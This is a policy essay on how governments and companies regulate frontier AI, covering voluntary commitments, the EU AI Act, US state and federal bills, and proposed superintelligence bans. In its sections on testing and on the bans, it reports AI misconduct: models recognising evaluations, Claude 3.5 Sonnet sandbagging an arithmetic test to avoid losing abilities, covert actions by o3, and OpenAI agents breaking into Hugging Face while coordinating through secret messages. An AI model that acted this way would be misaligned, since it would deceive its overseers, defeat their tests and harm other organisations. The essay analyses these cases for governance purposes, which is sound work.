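OpenAI also wants developers to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. A full "safety case" is a structured argument backed by evidence, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

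### Testing at the government's request

The US government has tested some AI models without a law requiring companies to allow it. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models directly.

In 2026 the government also asked companies to limit access to new models. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could have its capabilities assessed, then released it to the public on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities.

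This arrangement gives a government some of the benefits of a licence without years of legislation. But when officials make requests one at a time, other developers cannot easily tell which abilities will lead to a restriction or what they must show to have it lifted. The requests are also not always as voluntary as they look, because a company may find it hard to refuse, particularly if it sells to the government.

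### How far promises can go

Speed is the best argument for voluntary action. OpenAI rewrote its research rules within weeks of the July break-in, whereas the EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban. OpenAI's engineers knew which systems had failed and which work could safely resume, and an outside regulator would have needed time to find out. Voluntary commitments can also serve as a draft for legislation. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments helped lay the foundation for national regulation, and lawmakers have since built on companies' frameworks.

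The pauses are weaker evidence for relying on promises than they first appear. OpenAI acted under scrutiny from politicians and journalists, after its models had broken into its own systems and another company's, so it had strong reasons to fix the problem regardless of its commitments. Neither pause lasted more than about two weeks, although some work stayed on hold for longer. A company might behave differently if the danger fell entirely on other people, or if safety required it to stop for a year.

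Nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. The commitments also leave out some developers. The original sixteen Seoul signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. The chemical companies that gave up PFOA had a common numerical target and replacements ready to sell, but AI companies have no common measure of danger and no safer product that would earn as much as a more capable model.

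The leading companies increasingly accept that they cannot manage the risks alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development, and in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) says in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

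OpenAI has since asked for binding rules while continuing to seek voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to change companies' incentives so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. The company has also proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

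## AI laws that require safety frameworks and testing, 2024 to 2026

Some governments began writing binding rules for frontier AI well before OpenAI asked for them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, and members of Congress proposed several federal versions in 2026. Most of these measures require the safety frameworks that companies already published voluntarily.

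*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a shortened version, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS says they are similar because the same few companies, academics and campaign groups advised lawmakers in Europe and America. Stricter proposals have been less successful. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills contains such a "kill switch".

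### The European Union's rules

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, but it regulates the most capable models mainly through management-based rules. The strictest of these apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, but the Act gives little detail on how to do this.

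The explanation is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Others, such as Meta, have to show it by different means. A signatory to the Code's safety chapter takes these steps:

1. It writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and states which tiers it will accept. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and large-scale manipulation.
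2. It tests the model and works out which tier it has reached.
3. It adds safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and otherwise holds the model back.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

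Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. According to CSIS, companies complained that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, said companies should not "grade their own homework".

Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, as it would under a voluntary framework, but the EU's rules let a regulator overrule that decision. The AI Office can examine a model, order changes and restrict its access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

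The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

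By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their models' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

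The dispute arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting anything on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. An analysis in Huxiu calls this a structural gap, since the lawmakers had finished products in mind. The Commission's guidelines partly address it by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a company that later sells the model has duties from the start of that run. But this reasoning does not clearly cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. The AI Office had announced no fine or recall by early December.

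### American state laws and Chinese content tests

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both define a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's rules also cover many smaller harms.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
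|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test |
| Main documents | Framework, and a report on each model for the AI Office | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Much the same as California |
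| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside testing | Expected, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used any | Optional, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

Under California's law, a developer's safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who is responsible within the company, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this framework the law's core requirement. The developer must follow its framework, and the law also protects employees who report dangers. However, the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company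 could set a very high threshold for danger and still fully comply.

A vague framework can also weaken enforcement, because the company that wrote it can claim to know best what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had another ability, which this one lacked, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

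The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss some dangerous models. From public estimates in May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above it and about fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold. The true numbers are probably higher, because leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. More seriously, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Unlike California, the Commission can respond by designating a smaller model.

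Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of large developers. California and New York dropped requirements for outside checks from the final versions of their bills.

China has a performance standard for AI, though it addresses a different danger. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

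These tests work because an assessor can read an answer and see whether it breaks the rules on political content, discrimination or privacy. They do not show whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon. China's national guidance on those dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

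### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require much the same frameworks and incident reports as California does. Its main addition is a required audit of large developers every six months. A licensed "independent verification organization" would inspect a developer's unredacted records, check its compliance and judge whether it was managing catastrophic risks adequately. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

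In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, called this a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by states into a national maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance because of the override. The override would also be hard to apply. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), points out that many state laws regulate development and use together. A state law on chatbots might still be enforceable if it covers how a company offers them, but not if it requires the company to train them differently.

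The same sponsors put a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, before the House in July as H.R. 9925. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every developer of a model over 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each release and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a public framework and an annual audit.
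- One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to its records at any time.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the secretary would have the burden of proof. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the maximum penalty for disobeying an order would be $10 million a day, and no federal official could restrict a model over catastrophic risk in any other way. This procedure, which a court could review, would replace informal requests such as those the government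 made to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the state laws to setting a result. Verifiers would judge whether a company has reduced risk to an "acceptable" level, which the text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and could also cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the pandemic is one in 1,000, the expected loss is

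0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

and the model is acceptable. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model is unacceptable. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between the two figures. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also weighed harm against usefulness, and the EPA struggled to defend its conclusions in court even about asbestos. The AI bill at least gives the first judgement to a specialist with access to the evidence, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

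Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the government could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for dropping the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, although the bill invites the public to report incidents. The bill does shorten the usual deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours.

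### The Senate draft

In September Senate negotiators discussed giving developers of the most capable models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and letting the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) attributed these terms to Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

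Suppose a company trains a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and adds filters. Its testers get past the filters once in 500 attempts, and the company decides to release the model. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask for proof that the company had taken reasonable steps, and could also send government auditors to test the model (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026, a repost of a Reuters article). Suppose the auditors' attackers are more skilled and get through once in 50 attempts.

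The government could then block the release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A judge would have to decide whether filters that fail once in 50 attempts are a reasonable precaution, with no acceptable failure rate in the law and no earlier case to follow. California might be unable to enforce its own law, because the draft would override state laws on such risks. If the company lost, it could not release the model, but under the reported terms its staff could still use it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover that use.

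On the scale from principle to prohibition, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Form | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Management-based rule, with power to withdraw a model | The company, then the AI Office |
| California and New York laws | Management-based rule | The company |
| China's content tests | Performance standard for answers | The government, through fixed pass marks |
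| Great American AI Act draft | Management-based rule with audits | The company, checked by a licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act | Management-based rule with a broad safety benchmark and temporary bans | A licensed verifier, or the commerce secretary in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Binding duty of care, with power to block individual models | The government, then a court |

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still before a House committee in September. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September.

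In September, Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

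Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. Democrats would still need the signature of President Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate.

### Whether AI safety can be measured

A coalition that includes ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants the government to set binding safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. ARI (2026) published the coalition's letter to the Senate in September. A performance standard would have to be based on something the government can measure.

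One possible measure is how much a model helps a novice. Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with a search engine, and the law allows a model to raise this to less than 25%. The number of people needed in each group to tell the two rates apart is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* is 0.20 and *p₂* is 0.25. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The answer is about 1,090, so the trial needs nearly 2,200 novices for a single model.

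A smaller trial can still detect a large effect. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of error of about 13 points on each figure. The model clearly helped, but a trial of that size would be too imprecise for enforcing a limit of five points. The test also covered only written plans, and a model might help much less with the practical work.

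Rapid AI progress makes any fixed test go out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the bill's thresholds only every two years. Longer tasks also make testing slower and more expensive, because someone has to build each task and find out how long a skilled person needs for it.

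Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. A real company with alert security staff might do better. But once a model always succeeds, the test shows only the minimum it can do.

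### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, and its developer may not know.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for random guessing. Today's models are far more capable, so they may well recognise tests more reliably.

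A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, though nobody had told it to do badly. If a model did the same in a test of dangerous biology, it could pass a performance standard it should fail.

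Conversely, a model may behave well only when it detects a test. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act covertly, such as by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. The researchers could see this partly because the model wrote out its reasoning, evidence that developers may not always have.

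A single test before release also can't account for capabilities that people add to a model afterwards. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that additions such as better prompts and access to tools can improve performance on some tasks as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. These additions usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model could therefore pass a test in March and exceed the same limit in June, with its weights unchanged. A test just before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

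### How regulators could respond

Testers can vary their tests, use realistic tasks and examine the model's internal activity. Outside testers have less reason than the company selling the model to hope for a good result. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no market for independent checks exists yet, so the government should do the checks first and approve any private firms that take over later. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can test frontier models, at least when the developers cooperate.

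Private verifiers need close supervision because the developers would choose and pay them. New Zealand's private building certifiers competed for customers in this way and approved houses that later leaked. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent a repeat by setting rules on conflicts of interest and requiring a yearly review of the verifiers' independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. This penalty offers less protection against rare catastrophes, because the verifier would probably lose its licence only after the disaster.

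Incident reports give regulators evidence from outside testing, but California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, such as death or injury. A model that escaped and hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. That definition would give regulators better evidence, because they cannot learn from near misses if they hear only about injuries.

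Safety cases let a developer combine several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Once a model succeeds at the hardest available tests of dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use that argument. It must then show that its safeguards would contain the model, or that the model would behave safely without them. Both claims are harder to prove. A regulator also needs enough expertise to notice what a persuasive case leaves out.

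Monitoring after release avoids the artificial conditions of laboratory tests. A developer can look for suspicious accounts, unexpected actions by agents and new ways around its filters, then change the safeguards or withdraw access. It loses most of these options if it has published the model's weights.

Lawmakers could already set numerical limits for some individual safeguards. If testers make 3,000 randomly chosen attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such attempts. This is far quicker than checking a limit on nuclear meltdowns, which takes thousands of reactor-years of operation. But the result covers only the kinds of attempt sampled, and a determined attacker will look for others.

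## Proposals to prohibit AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

A company can satisfy most AI safety laws by writing a plan and following it, even if its model is dangerous. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to forbid the most dangerous models. Their main target is superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work.

### Banning a use and banning an ability

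The EU already bans some AI, but only for particular uses. Article 5 of the AI Act listed eight prohibited practices when the EU adopted it in 2024. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

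Under these rules an employer may not use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Others may still use the same software, for example a market researcher studying volunteers as they watch an advertisement. An inspector only has to find out how the employer uses the software.

A use prohibition is less useful when a system does something nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen to attack them. A rule against using AI to attack computers would have applied to OpenAI only if a court held the company responsible for what its models did. A capability prohibition would have applied earlier, as soon as OpenAI had a model able to carry out such an attack.

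### From the pause letter to the Security Council

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. The letter did not specify how to measure a system's power or which capabilities to prohibit, so a government willing to act would have had to work out what to ban.

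Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and on ways to enforce them. They gave examples but left the final list to governments. Some examples were uses of AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons, and others were closer to capabilities, such as being able to copy itself without permission.

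A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers but does not name anyone to judge when they have met it.

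The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September 2026. The Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China both have a veto, so it could not impose a ban that either opposed. Trump had stated the American position in the General Assembly that week, opposing what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

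Trump was more cautious after meeting President Xi Jinping in November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a blog post by jacquesthibs, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting adds little detail. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slower development, and some readers doubt that its warning signalled a change of policy.

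The British government opposes a domestic ban but wants an international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would pursue this through its 2027 G20 presidency. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), which is much less than a ban. By early December, less than four weeks before the campaigners' deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines.

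### The American bill

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493. The bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

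Sanders and Casar had changed the wording. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance. That would have banned a system that was as good as people at most work but no better. As the sponsors and reporters describe them, neither version specifies which people to compare the system with. A model that beats the average adult at 90 tasks out of 100, but beats the best specialist at only 20, would be superintelligent compared with the average adult but not with the specialist.

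It is even harder to test whether a system could disempower humanity, because nobody can safely let it try. The bill therefore also bans any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
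- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. An individual could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

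The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, so a later government could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

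### Applying the ban to present models

The ban on automating AI research matters most for today's developers. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be below 1.5. The extra use of AI therefore makes progress at least

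2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33

times as fast, and perhaps up to twice as fast.

A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and what "automate" means. If a model must be able to do the whole process without people, a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision may still be legal. If part of the process is enough, a model that only writes and runs experiments is already illegal. The sponsors' announcement supports the broader reading, because it said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

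Del Schlangen concludes in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built because of what later systems might do. Schlangen is probably right about the bill's effect. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, but a medical researcher who now relies on a general model such as Claude would probably lose access to it. Small and specialised systems could remain available.

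The sponsors would answer that waiting for proof of harm is too dangerous. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites the July break-in, in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated through secret messages, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents told one another they were violating their instructions. These events show that developers can lose control of current models for a time, but not that every model with one of the six traits is on the way to superintelligence. The bill must assume this to justify banning all such models.

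Sanders's office also says that companies have taken no "meaningful steps" to back their promises to pause. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which had already paused some training in August. But Casar makes a fair point that AI companies set their own limits on risk, which other dangerous industries are not allowed to do.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce, just as a biologist cannot always predict what an experiment will do to a virus. However, penalties for intentional violations alone would rarely apply, because developers train models to be generally capable and can say they never intended any particular dangerous ability. A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying which tests a careful developer must run during training.

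Several AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble, Cappelletti reports. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

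Later, in November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it in the new Congress. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a wider AI bill that would include a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

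A narrower bill would leave most uses of AI alone and target recursive self-improvement, the process that could make AI improve faster than people can check it. It would also need to define that term, which the American bill uses only once and never defines, according to Reason. Every leading developer uses AI to write code for the next model, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work people must still do.

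### The British bill

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, worked with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg to draft a bill to ban it in the UK. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026.

ControlAI's draft British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

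This definition avoids the question of whose intelligence to measure. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it could not threaten the authorities, while a system that was excellent at breaking into military networks but could do little else might count as superintelligent. Testers would also have to estimate how the police or army would respond to an attack, so the result would depend on the defenders as well as the model. Sobel used another definition in a separate amendment, which requires that the system be able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

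Like the American sponsors, ControlAI wants to stop developers before they reach the forbidden system. The draft treats three kinds of precursor differently:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. The government would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and for what purpose.
- **Skills**. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
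- **"Accelerants"**, starting with automated AI research. Deliberately pursuing it would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

The draft's test for automated research is more usable than the American bill's. Research counts as automated if an AI system determines or materially influences its goals, designs or methods without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. Claude probably influences the methods of the research it leads at Anthropic, so whether the company would break the law depends on when its staff approve each stage.

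A company could exploit this by having an engineer approve hundreds of proposals a day without reading them properly. In the draft's section on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the test for automated research has no such wording. Parliament could easily add it, but inspectors would then have to judge how carefully people had checked the work, which they could not tell from a signature.

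The two bills compare as follows:

| | United States: S. 5493 | United Kingdom: ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities |
| Precursors | Bans any system with one of six traits | Monitors resources, restricts skills and bans automated AI research |
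| Large training runs | Immediate pause at 10²⁵ operations | No automatic pause |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Company penalty | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines |
| International aim | Agreements and export controls | A duty to seek a worldwide ban |

A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore face a British fine of £2 billion, and up to about £2.7 million for each further day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model's weights and other materials used to build it.

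The penalties could apply to people who mean well. Suppose a British security firm deliberately trains a model to break into computer networks on its own, so that clients can repair the weaknesses it finds. Under the draft, improving that skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, and intending a benefit is no defence. The general-purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, by contrast, protects peaceful work. ControlAI would probably reply that a dangerous system can escape from a well-meaning developer as easily as from a malicious one. That is a good reason to regulate the firm, but it does little to justify threatening its engineers with life imprisonment. Judges would, however, have to consider each person's role and any steps taken to reduce the risk.

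Over 125 British lawmakers have backed a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). A smaller group of more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in September in support of a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The bill has little chance without government support, because bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

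### Removing a dangerous ability

Both proposals assume that developers can weaken a dangerous ability. The new American department would supervise the removal of such abilities, and British ministers would have to require developers to filter training data. How well such methods have worked so far depends on whether an ability relies mostly on specialised facts or on general skill.

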